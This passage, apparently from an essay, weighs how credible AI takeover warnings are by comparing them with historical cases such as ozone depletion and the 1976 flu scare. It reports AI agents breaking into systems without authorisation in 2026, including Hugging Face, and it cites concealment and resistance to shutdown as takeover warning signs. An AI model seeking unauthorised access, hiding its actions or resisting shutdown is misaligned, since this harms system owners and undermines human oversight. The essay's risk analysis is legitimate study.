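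Warnings about AI are mixed on these points. Some come from published experiments and from leading scientists such as Hinton and Bengio. Others come from campaigning organisations or from companies with a product to sell, and they compete for attention with many other fears about AI. This is a modest reason for doubt, but 31 cases can't support a firm rule. Rachel Carson, for example, wrote as a journalist and citizen, at a time of several other scares, when she warned that the pesticide DDT was harming wildlife.

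Clarke and Eddy assess a warning by examining the person who gives it, the kind of event predicted, the decision-makers and the critics. In a 2017 article, they asked whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Yudkowsky told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew. Studying the decision-makers and critics can help explain why people ignore a warning, but is less useful for judging whether it is true.

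A tested mechanism is a better guide to whether a warning is right. Molina and Rowland's warning about ozone had a tested mechanism, which Drexler's warning about self-copying machines lacked. The case for an AI takeover is somewhere in between. Experiments and the break-ins of 2026 support its early steps, but nobody has tested whether an AI could defeat organised resistance.

Early signs are useful only if they would be unlikely without the danger. The 1976 flu cases did not meet this condition, because a new strain can infect a few soldiers without starting an epidemic. The AI break-ins are more informative because developers didn't intend them, and people worried about misalignment had predicted that AI systems would seek unauthorised access. A steady increase in concealment and resistance to shutdown would be stronger evidence of a coming takeover, but the agents that attacked Hugging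 Face showed little of either.

Specialists also agree much less about AI than they eventually did about ozone. Many accept that the risk of extinction is above zero, but their estimates run from a fraction of 1% to more than 90%. Even broad agreement can be mistaken. Most of the experts who advised the US government in 1976 favoured vaccinating everyone as soon as possible. One suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. The head of the disease control agency feared that distributing the vaccine would take too long if the epidemic came.
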